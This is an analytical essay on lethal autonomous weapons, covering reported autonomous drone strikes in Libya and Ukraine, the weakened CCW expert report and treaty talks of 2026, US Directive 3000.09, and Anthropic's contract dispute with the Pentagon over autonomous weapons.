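The first well-known report came from a panel of experts for the UN Security Council in March 2021. It described fighting in Libya a year earlier, when troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar were retreating. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish loitering munition, had hunted the troops down. It added that users had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link, but it did not identify anyone killed in that mode or explain how it knew the mode was on. The word "or" also leaves open whether piloted drones did the killing. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the Kargu cannot attack until an operator presses a button.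 The report is weak evidence that a machine chose a human target, although many articles have repeated the claim as fact.

In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drones had found and attacked Russian vehicles on their own, on a small scale. The company stood to gain from the claim, and no independent witness confirmed it.

The claim about the ten Ukrainian drones near Bakhmut, which became public in June 2026, is more specific. Tom's Hardware reports that the army later sent piloted drones to inspect the area, which found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Nobody appears to have watched the attack, and on a heavily shelled part of the front something else could have killed the soldiers. The main source is a drone maker speaking at a press event. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the story as unconfirmed.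 The claim is believable, since drones could do this by 2024, but it needs a second source.

The strongest evidence concerns the attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigation, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), found that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. They contained small Nvidia computers, which are not sold in Russia but are available from resellers (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). Ukrainian specialists found pictures of the terrain and code for recognising certain kinds of target in the computer's unencrypted memory.

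No human can supervise or stop a drone in flight if it has no antenna, so the missing antenna is much stronger evidence than a manufacturer's claim. But the evidence came from Ukrainian officials, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Reporters photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article did not show the one that killed the three people.

The drone was also less independent than "fully autonomous" suggests. Its operators had sent it to a specific place, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Investigators believe that the software chose only the final aiming point, such as a propane tank. A human veto protects civilians from a machine's mistakes, but if the investigators are right, a person had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and a working abort button would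 have saved nobody unless that person changed their mind.

Ukraine is testing similar systems. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said its forces were trying out drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody had reported deaths from those tests by August 2026.

### The race to build autonomous forces

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth drew from Ukraine the lesson that armies win by adapting quickly and that no single type of drone is decisive. A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each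 of the armed services will also set up its own component.

In December the Autonomous Warfare Command was still mostly a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that set 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working version. The Pentagon was to consult Congress by the end of December and send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress did not act. The money to start it depends on a budget bill that may not pass, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

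Rivals have comparable programmes. Ukraine created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia followed in November 2025. China's armed forces describe AI-driven, "intelligentised" warfare as the next stage of military competition. In 2020 a Chinese state company released film of a lorry launching loitering munitions from 48 tubes, but the film does not show whether a person chooses the targets.

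All this is good evidence that governments fear falling behind in how many drones they have and how fast they improve them, but much weaker evidence that they must let machines choose human targets. The American memo tasks the new command with building cheap unmanned forces and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive equipment with inexpensive weapons. An army can do that with a person selecting each target, as most Ukrainian units do.

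Competition could still weaken human control. If Russia's antenna-free drones began destroying lorries that Ukraine's could not reach, Ukrainian commanders would face strong pressure to copy them, whatever their government had promised. Waiting for approval is the greatest disadvantage when the enemy does not wait, so a treaty that bound both sides would be easier to keep than one army's own policy. But commanders also have their own reasons to keep a person involved. A drone that misidentifies its target may hit their own troops, and Valle's article describes full autonomy as possibly feasible but hardly desirable from a military point of view.

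### Machines escalating against each other

Speed can also endanger the side that has it. Suppose two hostile navies each send out autonomous boats with orders to return fire, and one boat mistakes a warning flare for a shot and fires. If each side takes two seconds to respond and fires twice as many weapons as it has just faced, the volleys grow to 16 after eight seconds and to more than 1,000 after 20. The officers in charge might need the first eight seconds just to understand that something was wrong. Real fleets would not follow such a regular pattern, but the example shows how orders that seem reasonable on each side could start a battle that neither government wanted.

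Something similar has happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped drive the main American share index down by almost 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, before prices recovered. Regulators responded with automatic pauses in trading. Scharre points out that rival armies have no exchange that could halt them both. In a war game that the American think tank RAND reported in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The results of war games depend heavily on their scripts and players, so this one supports the worry about unintended escalation but does not show how likely it is.

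Uncrewed weapons can also make a crisis less dangerous, because losing one kills nobody. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared to retaliate but called off the strikes, saying he had learned that they would kill about 150 people and that this was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The absence of a pilot made restraint easier, but it still required a person with time to reconsider, because a system with standing orders to retaliate would have fired.

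Governments can therefore reduce the danger without slowing their defences. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles stops when none are left and does not attack whoever launched them. Striking back at a crewed ship or an airfield can nearly always wait the few minutes a person needs to find out what happened.

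## What states, armed forces and AI suppliers have accepted

No treaty requires governments to give a person those few minutes. The closest they have come to an agreed position on autonomous weapons is a report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. Russia, China and the United States joined the consensus, but the report is not binding. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the instrument could be a treaty or a set of guidelines.

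### The report of September 2026

The group dates from 2017, when states upgraded an earlier series of informal meetings, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress. Between 2024 and 2026 Robert in den Bosch led it through 30 days of formal meetings, working from a draft that he kept revising. The version of December 2025 was already a compromise, and states weakened it further to reach consensus:

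| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Change by 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes up the weapon | Weapons and components that are "functionally integrated" | Weapons and components "operating together" |
| Making, acquiring or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain", except for small numbers used in training or to develop countermeasures | The chair removed the paragraph |
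| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Knowledge of the weapon | States should ensure that users understand its capabilities and effects | States should ensure that its use and effects can be understood |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed on the last day, according to the Washington Post |
| Checking targets | A human assesses the legal obligations, including those raised by target selection | Human review of targets found by AI removed on the last day, according to the Washington Post |

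Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can find, select and attack a target, with fatal results, without an operator intervening. Read literally, this description excludes a machine that could maim people but not kill them, although the proposed rule also covers grave injury.

According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch stated the group's understanding of the paragraph for the record shortly before the adoption. The description covers a weapon that is given only a category of targets and determines which objects to attack. A "specific group of targets" is different because the people planning the attack have already determined the group. The munition in case A is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon, while a swarm sent against one known formation of tanks may not be. The US military makes almost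 the same distinction and has the same difficulty when the formation scatters.

Aurel Sari calls the description a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under the older wording, a component counted as part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to function. A launcher would count, but a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not, because the battery can fire without the data. In den Bosch told delegates that "operating together" means the same thing in less contentious language. Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one drone may spot a vehicle, a distant server may classify it and the nearest gun may fire. The next attack may involve a different drone, server and gun, so nobody could list the weapon's parts in advance.

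Sari thinks the capability test makes this worse. Any sensor that could feed an autonomous attack might become part of a weapon system, and states might then have to review its legality under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. He doesn't think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether the delegates intended it. The broad wording does have an advantage, because under a narrow one a government could put the software that chooses targets on a computer at headquarters, call it a planning tool, and claim that the drones at the front were not autonomous.

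The December draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems prohibited three kinds of use. States could not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). They also could not aim autonomous weapons at civilians, or use them if the effects of an attack could not be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The third prohibition is the most useful, because it would stop a commander from sending the munition in case A over a large town for a week. But all three apply duties that states already have, and none bans weapons that target people.

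The paragraph on manufacture and transfer would have added more, since it covered weapons before anyone used them. According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch removed it on 3 September because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal. Armenia had wanted the text to address the risk of such weapons being passed on to others.

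### Control, understanding and accountability

Moving the word "human" affects which nouns it describes, and Human Rights Watch had asked for it to apply to both. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier order and accepted the new one only because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Without that clarification, a state could count a weapon's own software as control.

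The draft text lost its wording on predictability twice. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the December draft had dropped a passage asking states to make the weapons' effects predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to their users. Similar language had returned by 1 September, when Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep it. On the final day, with the cameras off and outside observers gone, American and Russian diplomats got requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation deleted, along with the passages on ethics and on checking targets. The Washington Post reported this from documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, and Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relayed the report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Each of the two delegations had about ten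 lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

Austria's public account fits this. At a meeting the following week, its delegate said that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He still called the agreement on core elements no minor feat.

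A less prominent change may matter as much as the deletions. In den Bosch explained that nobody can easily ensure that a person understands something, so the text now calls for a weapon's effects to be understandable. If the army's test report shows that the munition confuses tractors with armour, but the commander in case A never opens the report, the army would fail the old wording but might satisfy the new one, because the commander could have understood the weapon's effects.

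The December draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States would have to operate the weapons within a responsible chain of command so that individuals were answerable, suppress violations, and maintain internal procedures for investigating incidents. The adopted report keeps measures on responsibility and accountability, but in den Bosch had cut one of its closing paragraphs to the essentials to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs. The draft did not lower the standard of proof for a war crime or create a right to compensation, so it would have helped the farmer's family mainly by making an honest investigation more likely.

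States have therefore accepted that humans must exercise judgement, that somebody must be responsible, and that some uses of these weapons are unlawful, but not that a person must be able to stop a particular strike. Türkiye put on record that the text does not require constant direct control.

Supporters of a treaty settled for less than they wanted. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By then more than 70 states regarded the group's work as a good enough basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

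### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

The CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, was to make the next decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol, the CCW's form of binding treaty, that same year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower version with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

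On 29 October, in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 163 countries voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to move to negotiations. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. This was a change for the United States, which in December 2024 had supported that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed it.

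The 163 votes overstate the support for a treaty, because the resolution asked for negotiations on "an instrument", which could turn out to be voluntary. Stop Killer Robots' count during the conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is a better guide, although it comes from a campaign and, according to Jurist, includes states that were only open to negotiating one. If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they are still a large majority of its 128 parties. But the CCW decides by consensus, so one determined opponent can block a treaty there.

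The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated its usual argument that existing law suffices. The talks on a treaty mandate collapsed on 21 November after an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report. The conference then told the experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether it is binding only after the drafting ends.

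The Swiss foreign ministry and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots said the mandate was diluted and would delay a ban on weapons that target people. Before the conference, it had said that states should reject any mandate that did not aim for a protocol, because such a mandate would waste their resources. Ziegler (2026) took the view in the title of *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, which was written for law students in Lausanne.

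The Swiss have a point, since Russia and the United States had preferred open-ended discussions but accepted a drafting exercise with an end date. But either of them can still refuse in 2028 to make the result binding, and what happened in September suggests that they will also remove much of its content before then. The CCW last produced a protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left behind after a war. António Guterres asked states in 2023 to conclude a treaty by 2026, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), but they have now missed that date.

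States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No state would have a veto, so the rules could be much stricter. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty and would probably stay out of this one. A treaty without them can still change what other armies buy and what the public regards as acceptable, though members may leave when they feel threatened. In 2025 five European countries that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, announced they were leaving the mine treaty.

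Governments have gone further for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them, and Congress wrote a similar policy into American law the next month. The Biden-Xi statement is a political commitment covering one decision that hardly anyone wants to automate, so it gives little indication of what either government would accept for a drone that searches for and attacks tanks.

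### What American policy requires

The United States has had written rules on autonomous weapons since 2012. *So just what is a killer robot*, an article published by the US Air Force's university, traces the most common definition of these weapons to those rules. Under the current version, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets after activation with no more input from an operator. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a person must make any assessment it reserves to the operator.

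The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human in the loop, though many people read it that way. What is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, and the judgement may consist of deciding where, when and why to launch, as it does for the commander in case A. The directive does not require anyone to approve the munition's choice of target after launch, or to be able to veto it.

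It does require developers to test a weapon realistically, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. If the weapon cannot finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or seek further instructions from an operator. Anyone who authorises or operates it must follow the law of war. The Pentagon's principles for AI, which include reliability and traceability, also apply. The Washington Post pointed out that American diplomats in Geneva helped remove from the international text safeguards similar to those in their own department's policy.

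Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, first before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the official in charge of research at the first review and the one in charge of procurement at the second. Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator has already selected.
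- Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the field by attacking objects.
- Autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

A ship's missile-defence gun thus needs no special review, but both versions of the munition in case A do. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the weapon's legal review. The procedure makes it harder to field a bad weapon by accident. It does very little to stop a department that wants the weapon, because the department's own officials conduct the reviews, grant the waivers and can rewrite the directive.

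In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Tan reported that the government had not published a new version by late September, after the deadline had passed.

Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report to it. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. A 2024 law requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a December 2025 law requires notice of waivers. None of these laws gives an operator the power to stop a strike. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, a bill that would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. The bill comes much closer to the proposed rule, but "authorisation" is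 again ambiguous, since it could mean authorisation of the mission, which the commander in case A has already given.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI companies have tried to set limits through their contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's model, Claude, was already running on classified military networks under terms that prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", which was incompatible with both restrictions.

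Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. On 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the best AI systems at the time were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to help make them reliable and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

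Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement and had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal. But it would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Officials also worried that a contractual limit might hinder the department in an emergency such as a missile attack. Anthropic replied that all the terms it had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

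When the deadline came, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage or spying. The label threatened business worth far more than the contract, because other military contractors would have to keep Claude out of their defence work.

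Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures before her. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation made under the other statute while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers in wartime than to one company's financial losses. Both orders were interim, and neither court had to decide whether AI was reliable enough to run a weapon.

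Anthropic's exclusion of fully autonomous weapons was narrow. According to press reports in March, Claude was in use within the Maven system during the first American strikes on Iran, the day after Trump's order. This use did not conflict with the exclusion, because people approved those strikes. A limit on fully autonomous weapons would not have protected the school in Minab, because the failures there were old data and hurried checking.

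### The terms that other companies accepted

xAI had already agreed to any lawful use on classified networks before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement reflected principles much like Anthropic's, including human responsibility for the use of force.

The wording OpenAI published bars the Pentagon from using its models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or the department's policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, does not require a human in the loop. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the directive as it stood in 2023, so a later revision would not loosen the terms, but the 2023 version does not provide for a human veto.

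As a practical safeguard, OpenAI would also run its models only in data centres, not on weapons, and keep its own staff involved. This makes it difficult to use a model in a drone that has lost its radio link. It does not stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets for connected drones, so the contract's wording still matters.

Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. In April 2026 news organisations reported that it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose on classified networks. The reported contract stated that the models were not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with several companies, including Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia,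 but not Anthropic.

### Whether a supplier or a government should set the limit

One argument for leaving the limit to government is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. A law is also public and applies to every supplier, while contracts vary between firms and are often secret. It is also dangerous to let a private company decide, possibly in the middle of a war, that an operation falls outside its terms. Someone who welcomes Anthropic's restriction might object if another supplier refused to let its software defend a country its owner disliked.

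Anthropic's defenders reply that declining to sell something is not governing. The Pentagon was free to buy from a competitor, and did. They also argue that a manufacturer knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does. Aircraft makers, for example, set limits on speed and load without being seen as commanding the air force. Kelly and colleagues found inconsistency in even the best models, which gives this argument some support, although they tested newer models than the ones Anthropic was selling in February.

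Anthropic's limits differ from ordinary safety limits, however, because a company that runs its model on its own servers may be able to block a use or withdraw the service. An aircraft maker may refuse to honour the warranty if a pilot exceeds the permitted speed in an emergency, but it does not take the aircraft back. The Pentagon could reasonably demand that a supplier never interrupt a system soldiers depend on, and that any dispute wait until the operation is over. That would address the worry about emergencies without requiring the supplier to approve every lawful use in advance.

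The argument from reliability also applies only while models are unreliable. If a future model passed the tests, Amodei's stated reason for refusing would disappear, and people who share Asaro's view that a human must make each decision to kill would get no further help from the company. Whether to forbid a weapon that works is a moral and political question, and a legislature is better suited to answer it than an AI company, which has no special knowledge of such questions.

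In the United States, no statute requires a human to approve an autonomous weapon's strike or be able to stop it, and the defence department can change its own directive. Allowing "any lawful use" therefore does not guarantee the limit. Officials said that they did not want weapons without human involvement, but a later secretary could abandon that intention. Putting it into the contract would have constrained them little if they meant to keep to it, though they could fairly answer that accepting one company's condition would invite others.

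The government's response is harder to defend than its position on the contract. It could have ended the agreement and bought another model. When it treats the company as a security threat, other suppliers learn that they may lose their business for stating a safety concern, and engineers who know of a fault become less likely to report it. That is a bad result even for someone who thinks only the government should decide how its weapons are used.

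Suppliers have limited power. OpenAI announced an agreement less than a day after Anthropic's refusal. A company that lets people download its model has even less control over how they use it. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some linked to the armed forces, had adapted one of Meta's Llama models to process military intelligence, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. The companies in this dispute do not supply the small recognition programs that steer most drones in Ukraine, so their contracts would not cover the munition in case A.
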